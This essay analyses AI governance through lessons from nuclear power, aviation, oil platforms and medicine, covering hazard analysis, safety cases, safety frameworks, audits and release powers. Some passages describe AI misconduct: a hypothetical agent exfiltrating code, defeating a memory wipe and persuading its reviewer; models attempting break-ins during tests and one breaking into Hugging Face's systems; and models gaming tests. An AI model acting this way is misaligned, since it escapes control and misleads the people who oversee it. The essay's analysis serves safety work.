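*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover four subjects: the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The works on domestic safety are the most optimistic. They suggest, for instance, that a developer should have to show that its risks stay below a limit set in advance, and that a single outside body with technical expertise should oversee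 the developer.

The literature is much more critical of proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material around the world. The agency has had trouble enforcing its rules. Software is harder to track than uranium, private companies lead its development, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has united governments on the danger. One of the reviewed works argues that inspections could still work if they tracked computer chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers. Another cautions that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nothing in nuclear history resembles a developer publishing its model for anyone to download.

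Hatz argues that even a loose analogy can be useful. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, make bold proposals respectable, and show which past mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locks in one country's lead could be rejected for the same reason.

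The optimism about domestic rules calls for some caution. The review includes only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so it leaves out critics who dismiss the comparison in general terms. Most of the works propose measures without testing them. The proposals that draw on power stations assume an operator who knows the plant, but a ministry renting a foreign model lacks comparable knowledge of the model.

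### Warning signs that people learn to live with

Borrowed rules can fail because of the organisation that applies them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters and find each problem again in AI:

- Organisations underestimate risk. Knowledge of the temperatures at which the space shuttle Challenger could safely fly got lost between teams before it broke apart in 1986. AI developers treat good test scores as proof of safety.
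- Incentives favour speed and growth. At Boeing, business pressure suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX. At AI companies, safety reviewers often can't veto a release.
- Rushing becomes permanent. Soviet leaders hurried the building of reactors before the Chernobyl disaster, and AI companies release trial versions on which others then depend.
- Bad news doesn't travel. When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank revealed a dangerous exposure to interest rates, the bank changed the test's assumptions. It collapsed about two and a half years later.
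- Safe parts do not make a safe system. Developers add filters to a model and assume that the product is now safe.
- Blame lands on the last person in the chain. After the 2018 Uber crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian.

Kroll and colleagues conclude that AI is less exceptional than its developers think. They point out that large internet companies already keep complex, constantly changing services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and engineers can delay new launches once a service has used up that allowance. But outages cost the company itself money. Where the harm falls on outsiders, the researchers expect that regulation or other outside pressure will have to provide the incentive to prevent it.

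A related paper, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), is about how organisations get used to danger. Its title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's rockets on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was dangerous.

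The paper identifies four causes and finds all of them in AI companies. Competition puts pressure on safety work. Companies treat past releases without a disaster as evidence that the next will be safe. Warnings stay inside the teams that discover them. Outside oversight is weak because developers write and enforce their own safety frameworks, which are published commitments to take precautions when a model reaches set levels of dangerous capability.

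This account is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues accept that it isn't proven. A company that revises its safety framework may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. They propose checking whether revisions tend to follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or competitors' releases, which would suggest slipping standards. Both papers also start from disasters, and Perrow noticed a problem with that method. Investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, but nobody checks the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

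The danger is easier for a deployer to observe. If clerks correct five misread invoices a week, after three months five will seem normal, and nobody will ask whether the next one could be for a million. The ministry can write down before launch how many errors should stop the agent, when nobody yet has a backlog that makes them reluctant to stop it.

### Designing the hazard out

Adding a second device in case the first fails is a common response to a hazard, but Leveson and colleagues rank such duplication among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. Challenger's rockets had a backup seal that failed along with the first. The backup had also made managers more confident about launching in the cold. On one experimental NASA aircraft, every software problem in flight tests came from the system that managed the duplicate controls. A second AI model that checks the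 first may likewise miss what the first misses, particularly if both come from the same developer.

The alternative is to remove the hazard. A factory can replace a toxic chemical with a harmless one, or use plugs that fit only the right socket. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Kroll and colleagues say AI research neglects this approach.

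The agriculture ministry's sixty overpayments happened because the agent took the amount from the invoice. The ministry could have the treasury's system take the amount from the purchase order, which a person has already approved, and let the agent decide only whether the two documents match. A misread amount could then delay a payment but not increase it. The agent might still match an invoice to the wrong order, so the ministry would still need its other safeguards, though they would have fewer errors to catch.

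Making a design safer usually means losing some other benefit. Under the new arrangement, a clerk would have to handle every partial delivery and agreed price change. The approach also works better for a narrow task than for a general-purpose assistant, because the deployer can't list in advance what people will ask the assistant to do.

### Can a practice work before anyone understands the hazard?

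Critics have serious reasons to doubt that safety practices from other industries suit advanced AI. Nobody knows all the ways it can fail, and a model may change before inspectors finish examining it. One model can also serve thousands of offices, so a fault can appear in all of them at once, whereas one airliner's crash doesn't bring down the others. In 2024, for example, a faulty update to a widely used security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

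Aviation has some experience with faults that affect a whole fleet. Every 737 MAX had the same software, and authorities could ground them all because they knew where the planes were. A developer can similarly withdraw a model that it rents out, but nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

Other industries, such as those using steam boilers, also adopted safety practices before they fully understood their technology. In 1817, after a fatal explosion in London, a parliamentary committee recommended inspections, pressure tests and two safety valves on each boiler. Explosions continued for decades and killed many people. Leveson explains that engineers knew a great deal about steam engines but little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it, and their safety devices failed. In her account, accident rates dropped quickly only after engineers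 understood what happened inside boilers, well after the middle of the century. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) gives more credit to experience, and describes decades of progress in which designers and operators learned mostly from accidents.

Later industries followed a similar order. Regulators had allowed Three Mile Island to run before its designers realised that steam in the reactor could mislead the operators. The chemical industry launched Responsible Care five years after the Bhopal disaster, and a similar leak had occurred there a year before it. Aviation is the most encouraging case. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) says that regulation, including the 1958 law that created a single American aviation authority, contributed to a more than thousandfold improvement in safety. Regulation doesn't explain all of that improvement,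 because aircraft also changed. Perrow notes that the jet engine is simpler than the piston engine it replaced.

History therefore only partly supports the reply. Governments can borrow safety practices without waiting for a theory of AI, but they should start with those that work whatever the cause of the failure, such as limiting boiler pressure, grounding a fleet or capping daily payments. A certificate that a system fails less than once in a million times, by contrast, depends on known ways of failing and a design that stays the same. For now, a certificate of this kind makes sense only for one version of a model doing one narrow job. Lomera's treasury could accept one for a model that reads a single type of invoice, with a much higher permitted error rate, and should ask for a new one after every update.

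## Finding hazards and arguing that a system is safe

Almost nobody can yet supply a trustworthy failure rate for an AI system. A government deciding whether to approve a system must therefore judge how people looked for hazards and estimated the risk, and whether their evidence supports the claim that the system is safe enough.

Developers mostly look for hazards informally. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method. Even if a workshop produces a good list of hazards, nobody can tell what is missing from it.

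### Four steps, with the payment agent as the example

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard-finding method based on Leveson's systems view of accidents. Engineers use it for aircraft, cars and railways. The agriculture ministry could have gone through STPA's four steps before the payment agent entered any invoices.

The team first names the losses, which are outcomes that the people affected would not accept. Here the ministry might lose public money, or a supplier might go bankrupt waiting for payment. The team then lists the hazards that could lead to each loss, such as a payment larger than the purchase order. For each hazard, it writes a rule for the system that forbids it, such as "no payment may exceed its purchase order."

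**A diagram shows who controls what.** Each person, team and program gets a box, and arrows show the orders one box can give another and the information that comes back. The developer updates the model, the agent enters payments, the treasury's system freezes batches, and a named official can cut off the agent's access. Gaps show up quickly in such a diagram. In this one, no arrow shows the official being told that the developer has updated the model.

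The team lists the **unsafe control actions**. For each order, it asks whether harm could result if nobody gives the order, if someone does, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or not long enough. The table answers these questions for the official's power to cut off the agent.

| Question | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | The agent goes on overpaying |
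| The order does harm | The cut-off comes halfway through a batch, and clerks pay some invoices a second time by hand |
| Wrong time | The official acts at noon, after the bank has sent the morning's payments |
| Wrong duration | The official restores access before anyone has rerun the old test invoices |

**Finding the causes.** The official might act too late for several reasons. The alert may go to the contractor's mailbox. The official may be on leave without a deputy, or may assume that the daily cap catches anything serious. The minister may have promised suppliers that the backlog will be gone by Friday. Testing the model would not reveal any of these causes. Most of the remedies are cheap, such as a second telephone number, a deputy, and a written rule that the official needs nobody's permission to act.

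The same questions might have exposed the weakness that let eleven overpayments through on two quiet days. One obvious reason the treasury's system might not freeze a batch is that there are too few invoices to reach the cap, though this would have been harder to spot beforehand than it is in hindsight.

### What Mylius found that an earlier analysis had left out

Mylius tried the method on a harder case, in which an AI company gives a research agent access to secret code without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The loss to prevent is the agent sending the code outside the company. Korbak and colleagues had already published a sketch of a safety argument for this scenario, which Mylius could use for comparison.

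His analysis includes several causes that the sketch leaves out. In one, the security team notices an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because managers want the research finished, and the team has no authority to overrule them. In another, a command to wipe the agent's memory between tasks fails because of a bug, and nobody checks whether the wipe worked. The agent might also persuade the human reviewer that its suspicious work is harmless, with no second person checking the reviewer's decisions.

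This comparison is an easier test of STPA than a real trial would be. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be complete, and Mylius chose his examples to show a range of causes. He accepts that other systematic methods might find the same ones. He also worked from a published description, so nobody yet knows what STPA would find inside a real AI company. Still, two of the three causes involve people and management, where a team of software engineers is least likely to look.

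The usual complaint about STPA is that it takes too much time. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Google judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Lomera can't spare its two engineers for that long, but they can choose one loss, such as an urgent patient waiting too long because of the hospital's triage system, and examine only the orders that could lead to it.

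### How other industries put numbers on risk

STPA identifies causes but does not estimate probabilities, as risk modelling does. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as tracing each path from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe the result would be, and compares its use in five industries.

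Nuclear engineers were the first to map possible accidents on a large scale, in a 1975 American reactor study that combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree begins with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes. For example, the reactor might lose its emergency water if both pumps fail, or if one shared valve sticks. The valve deserves attention first because it can cause the failure alone.

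Engineers then estimate the probabilities from operating records, component tests and expert judgement. They use them to calculate how often the core is likely to melt, how often radiation would escape, and how it would affect people nearby. Interest in the method grew after the Three Mile Island accident.

Nuclear regulators also set pass-or-fail tests that don't depend on probability. A plant's operator has to show that the reactor would survive each accident on a fixed list, such as a sudden loss of coolant combined with the worst single failure in a safety system. Similarly, aviation companies rate many hazards by likelihood and severity, but an airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens.

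Touzet and colleagues also find some mixture of the two approaches in the other industries. Banks mostly calculate the probability of losses, but regulators also make them show that they could withstand a severe recession. Cybersecurity specialists score known flaws by severity and have little data on rare, expensive attacks. The US Navy's submarine safety programme relies least on probability. It certifies a submarine only on verifiable evidence, which excludes probability estimates.

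For AI, Touzet and colleagues sketch one possible arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with a limit on harm that society has set in advance. They object to treating scores on capability tests as measures of risk, because risk also depends on who uses an AI system, where, and with which safeguards.

They also argue that the worst outcomes must have zero probability, and they want pass-or-fail guarantees against them. But they concede that AI developers can't give such guarantees today. Nobody can list every severe accident a general-purpose model might cause, and models sometimes find ways around rules. They therefore call for research into AI systems that engineers can prove are safe.

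The other industries do not achieve zero. A system that survives every accident on a list may still fail in one that nobody listed. A deployer can still use this kind of test now by applying it to the ordinary software around the model. For example, the ministry can submit a batch of dummy payments above the cap and check whether the treasury's system freezes it.

### Two safeguards that fail together

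The figures in this example are invented. A developer's customers run its agents two million times a day, and one run in a million includes a dangerous action, such as deleting a company's records. A monitor, which is software that watches the agents and stops suspicious actions, misses 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. Containment, meaning the limits on what an agent can reach, fails 10 per cent of the time. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, the number of accidents in a year is

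2,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 365 ≈ 3.7.

There are two dangerous actions a day, or 730 a year. The monitor misses about 36 of them, and containment stops all but three or four of those.

Now suppose containment fails in half the cases the monitor misses. That could happen if both rely on the same list of dangerous commands and the agent uses one that isn't on it. Accidents would then rise fivefold, to about 18 a year.

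Separate tests of the two safeguards wouldn't reveal the difference. Containment can fail in 73 of the 730 cases, or 10 per cent, in both versions. The versions differ in how many of those 73 failures coincide with the monitor's misses. In the worst case all the misses get through, causing about 36 accidents a year, even though each safeguard's own failure rate is unchanged. To measure the overlap, testers have to collect the actions that the monitor missed and try the containment on those.

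The same problem can arise without any AI in the safeguards. The agriculture ministry's daily cap and its hold on large payments are both settings in the treasury's system, so an administrator who raises the limits for the year-end rush could weaken both at once. Adding a third setting to that system would help less than asking the bank to apply its own limit.

At the first set of rates, a ministry with 3,000 runs a month would expect one accident in about 5,500 years. It therefore can't use its own clean record to check the developer's estimate, even though the developer's customers together have several accidents a year.

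### Are the numbers only guesses?

If a failure has never happened, a probability such as "one in a million" comes from somebody's judgement. This is a good objection to relying on such figures, and Mylius partly shares it. He thinks qualitative analysis may suit advanced AI better, because there is little data and calculations can fail for events without precedent. Touzet and colleagues themselves warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, and that experts tend to overrate failures they have recently heard about.

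Experts can improve their guesses by answering separately, reading an anonymous summary of the others' reasons, and then revising their answers. Researchers can also give experts evidence on which to base their estimates. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity specialists looked at tasks that a model could solve and estimated how likely an attacker using that model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. These estimates are still opinions, but other people can see the evidence behind them.

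The main reply is that refusing to use numbers doesn't remove the assumptions. An official who approves an agent because it has "several layers of protection" has assumed that the layers fail independently, probably without noticing. Anyone who has to write 0.10 in the calculation has to say where it came from. A numerical estimate can also be checked against what happens. If the developer's customers report nine accidents by the end of March, the estimate of 3.7 a year is very likely too low, whereas almost any accident record could be consistent with "low risk".

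This reply justifies some uses of the numbers and not others. If the rate of dangerous actions could be ten times higher or lower than one in a million, the first calculation gives anything from one accident in about three years to 36 a year. A regulator with a limit of ten a year couldn't tell from that whether the system met it. But the calculation still shows that testing the two safeguards together should come before improving the monitor from 5 per cent to 4. For now, governments should use such models to compare designs and choose the next test, and should be suspicious of anyone who offers one as proof that a system is below a legal limit.

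### Safety cases, from oil platforms to AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British law has required one for offshore oil and gas since the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. Workers on that North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded, and two connected platforms kept pumping oil while Piper Alpha burned. The disaster killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended requiring each operator to demonstrate to a regulator that its own installation was safe, instead of only following general rules.

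The approach suits a technology that changes faster than the rules, because the operator has to explain why this particular system is safe. It also lets the operator choose which argument to make.

A safety case divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the payment agent, the main claim might be that errors can't cost the ministry more than the daily cap. The smaller claims would be that the treasury's system counts every payment, that it freezes the batch at the cap, and that a clerk then investigates. The audit office's tests would be the evidence. A good safety case also lists what would defeat the argument. Here that includes small errors that stay under the cap day after day, as eleven overpayments did, because the ministry would lose money on them even if every claim about the cap were true.

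Mylius suggests using STPA to build a safety case. The case would start with claims that the system prevents each loss, followed by claims that it prevents each hazard that could lead to that loss. Evidence about every cause found in the analysis would support these claims. After a model update, this structure could show which claims to check again.

A safety case can fail because it relies on too many claims. If the main claim depends on ten independent smaller claims, and the author is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. A safety case can also fail because its author replaces a claim that can't be tested with one that can. For example, the author might replace "the triage system will not delay urgent patients" with "the triage system ranked 500 written cases correctly", and both author and readers may later forget that the claim changed.

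The most serious weakness of a safety case is that its author sets out to show that the system is safe. Touzet and colleagues cite Leveson's warning that people who write safety cases look for evidence that supports their conclusion, and that a persuasive argument can hide failures nobody has examined. Leveson argues that they should try to show that the system is unsafe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

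Advanced AI adds a difficulty that oil platforms don't have. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic warns that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. If they do, good behaviour in a test will be weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Some developers still use safety cases. Google DeepMind's framework allows external release of a model that has reached a critical capability level only after an internal body judges the safety case adequate.

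### Safety frameworks and the thresholds in them

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, which ties precautions to levels of dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, none of them Chinese.

| Element | Companies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against dangerous uses of a released model | 12 |
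| Some internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model's files against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The counts show what companies have written down, not how well they follow it. The elements at the bottom of the table matter more than their position suggests. If testers don't try hard to bring out a model's abilities, their results can place it below a threshold it has actually crossed.

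Most thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The first two are largely about misuse. A few frameworks also cover drastic accidents, such as people losing control of a model. No framework has a threshold for misreading invoices, so the ministry still has to do its own hazard analysis, even if the framework is excellent.

A threshold can trigger precautions even without proof that a model has reached it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release when a model reaches the "High" level, and also during development when it reaches "Critical". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It then began to monitor every use of Astra with tools.

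There had also been an accident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

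By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. The answers might have been in its training data, so the company built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI also tested the safeguards with requests meant to talk Astra into forbidden cyber work. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. In a simulation with decoy targets, the predecessor tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. The company released Astra on 3 September and at first limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

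The threshold led the company to slow valuable work and pay for more monitoring, though it is impossible to tell how much of this it would have done without the accident. OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs with tools, a gap its framework had not prevented. The company also wrote the threshold itself and decided when its safeguards were good enough.

A developer can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated the precautions it plans to take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about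 such limits is better than commitments a company won't keep. That may be right, but a foreign government that relied on the old promise now has a weaker one.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by contrast, adds an earlier set of thresholds that trigger an assessment and proportionate precautions before a model reaches the critical level. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework too.

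Law can make these promises more binding. California requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, although they still choose much of its content. The EU's code of practice calls for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Governments elsewhere should record the date and version of any framework a supplier shows them, and ask what the supplier removed in the latest revision.

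### How to recognise a paper exercise

Suppose Lomera's hospital asks the supplier of its triage system for a safety case and receives eighty pages. The government's two engineers have one afternoon to review it, so they shouldn't read it from the beginning.

Regulators can start by asking what changed because of the safety analysis. Serious analysis usually leads developers to make sacrifices, such as delaying a launch or dropping a feature. If the design stayed the same and every hazard in the document already had a safeguard, the developers probably just wrote down what they already believed.

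Next, the engineers can choose one claim that patients depend on, such as that a nurse can override the system at any time, and trace it to the evidence. Sometimes the evidence is another document that repeats the claim. If it is a test, they should find out which version of the model the supplier tested and whether real nurses took part on a busy night. Then they can go to the ward and ask the nurse on duty to override the system.

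Any probability should come with a range and the name of whoever estimated it. If the supplier has multiplied the failure rates of two safeguards, the engineers should ask for a test of both together. Without that test, they should treat the multiplied rate as optimistic.

They should also ask what discovery would make the supplier withdraw the safety case. A supplier that has looked hard for hazards can answer at once. It might say that it would withdraw the case if patients with chest pain had to wait longer, or if the model were updated to a new version. If the supplier says "nothing", that is a bad answer. The contract should list the discoveries that would invalidate the case and name the person at the hospital who will watch for them.

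## Independent checks, permission to release and liability

Lomera's two engineers can ask a nurse to override the triage system, but they can't inspect the company that trained the model behind it. Checking a developer requires access to its staff, records and unreleased models. A government that sets up such a check has to decide who does it and what happens if they find something wrong, because a critical report changes little if the developer can release the model anyway.

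### How aircraft, reactors and medicines get permission

An American airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. These delegates know the aircraft well and are on site when something changes, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the delegates who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

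The 737 MAX shows how delegation can fail. Boeing's new software could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not find out. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress banned manufacturers from interfering with the delegates and gave the FAA a say in choosing them.

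An AI regulator could delegate in the same way, and would probably have to because so few experts are available. Delegates could keep up with a model that changes every few months because they would already work where it is developed. But the regulator would need enough experts of its own to recognise which changes matter, and delegates would have to report any large gain in the model's abilities directly to the regulator. Otherwise, what happened with Boeing's software could happen again with each new version of the model.

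Nuclear regulators give permission in stages. Traditionally, an American company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors at the plants. They can go anywhere on site without notice, and the commission moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. If they find a serious problem, the commission can order a shutdown.

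The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't always act in time. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year, then let it run until February 2002, largely to spare the owner expense. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant.

For AI, the stages could be a large training run, use inside the company, release to a few customers, and general sale. Resident inspectors suit a changing model because they can watch changes as they happen instead of waiting for the developer to apply for permission. They would need a legal right of entry, a good understanding of how developers train models, and a rule about which changes return a model to the previous stage. Only a country that hosts a developer can impose all of these measures.

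A medicine's maker has to show in human trials that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is harmful. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence on thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, and elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

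A trial makes sense for an AI system with one job. Lomera's hospital could use the triage system in some wards, keep the old procedure in others, and compare how long urgent patients wait. But a general-purpose model has no single outcome to measure. Time is also a problem. The American medicines regulator aims to finish a standard review in about ten months. If AI reviews took as long and a developer replaced its model every four months, each model would be two or three versions out of date when it was approved.

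The same regulator has a partial solution for medical devices that contain AI. The maker can submit a plan that describes which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the regulator approves the plan, those changes need no new application. This works well when the maker controls the model, but less well when it rents a model that somebody else updates.

### What outside auditors get to see

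According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), advanced AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. Most outside assessors work from public information and products that anyone can use. A developer that gives assessors more access usually does so under a private contract, and can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish.

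A January 2026 paper proposes audits in which independent experts use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims. The paper grades each audit by "AI Assurance Level" (AAL), according to how much confidence its findings deserve.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can judge | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company tells them | Mainly one system | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
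| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less of the company's word | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions | The full range of systems, procedures and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to expose a company that is deceiving them | As AAL-3, with serious deception ruled out | No |

Auditors' access should grow with the level. It can include the model's inner workings, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, board papers and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

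Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing models and the software around them. An audit should therefore list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Several of these researchers work for METR and other evaluators that would be obvious candidates to carry out such audits, but the paper's description of current practice fits the public record.

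Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a good example of what an outside review can achieve today. One part covers misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

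Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate" as a basis for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore gives little reason to expect that the risk from the next, more capable model will also be low.

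Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after seeing Anthropic's comments.

An earlier review had a similar result. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

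Evaluators have since gained much better access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive confidential data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public can't fully check the reasoning behind METR's broader findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators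 had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was free to disclose this removal. A foreign official who reads such a review should look for a disclosure of this kind, because without one the official can't tell whether the company cut something important.

### Who can stop a release today

None of METR's reviews could delay a model's release. The European Union comes closest to having that power. A developer doesn't need permission to release a model there, but the AI Office can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The first test of these powers is under way. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the AI Office judged OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the break-in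 met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, so OpenAI may not have had to report it.

In the United States, the main federal answer is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

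- controls inside the company that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems

A bad audit result therefore goes to the company's own board. The accord creates no legal duties but leaves room for future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he is also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

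Anthropic itself goes further in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes that government have legal authority to "block or deter" the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. At least one independent evaluator would have to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. They would address risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research.

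A draft bill from Anthropic leaked in October and disappointed safety advocates. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses critics including Nathan Calvin, who said the bill would override significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for blocking a model. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but defended its overall record.

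Even a strong power to block releases would not prevent accidents involving unreleased models. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face, so a ban on its sale would not have prevented the accident. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a developer's internal use of its models. A pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that this can be done. It assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

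### Capture, delay, political misuse and scarce experts

Evaluators can become too close to the companies they check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Some staff at the evaluator METR have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of them. METR takes no money from the companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to donors who have invested in Anthropic. Gyges considers the personal ties the most serious problem and Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement at any time the least serious.

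Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the new access, and METR has since criticized the company, which counts against the idea that friendship decides METR's findings. Gyges's point that access can be revoked still holds, and only a law could give evaluators a right to stay. But a public agency could also give way to developers, as the FAA and the nuclear commission both did to companies they supervised. Brundage and colleagues suggest making auditors disclose their financial ties, imposing a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and creating a body that can strike off bad auditors. These measures would help with public inspectors too.

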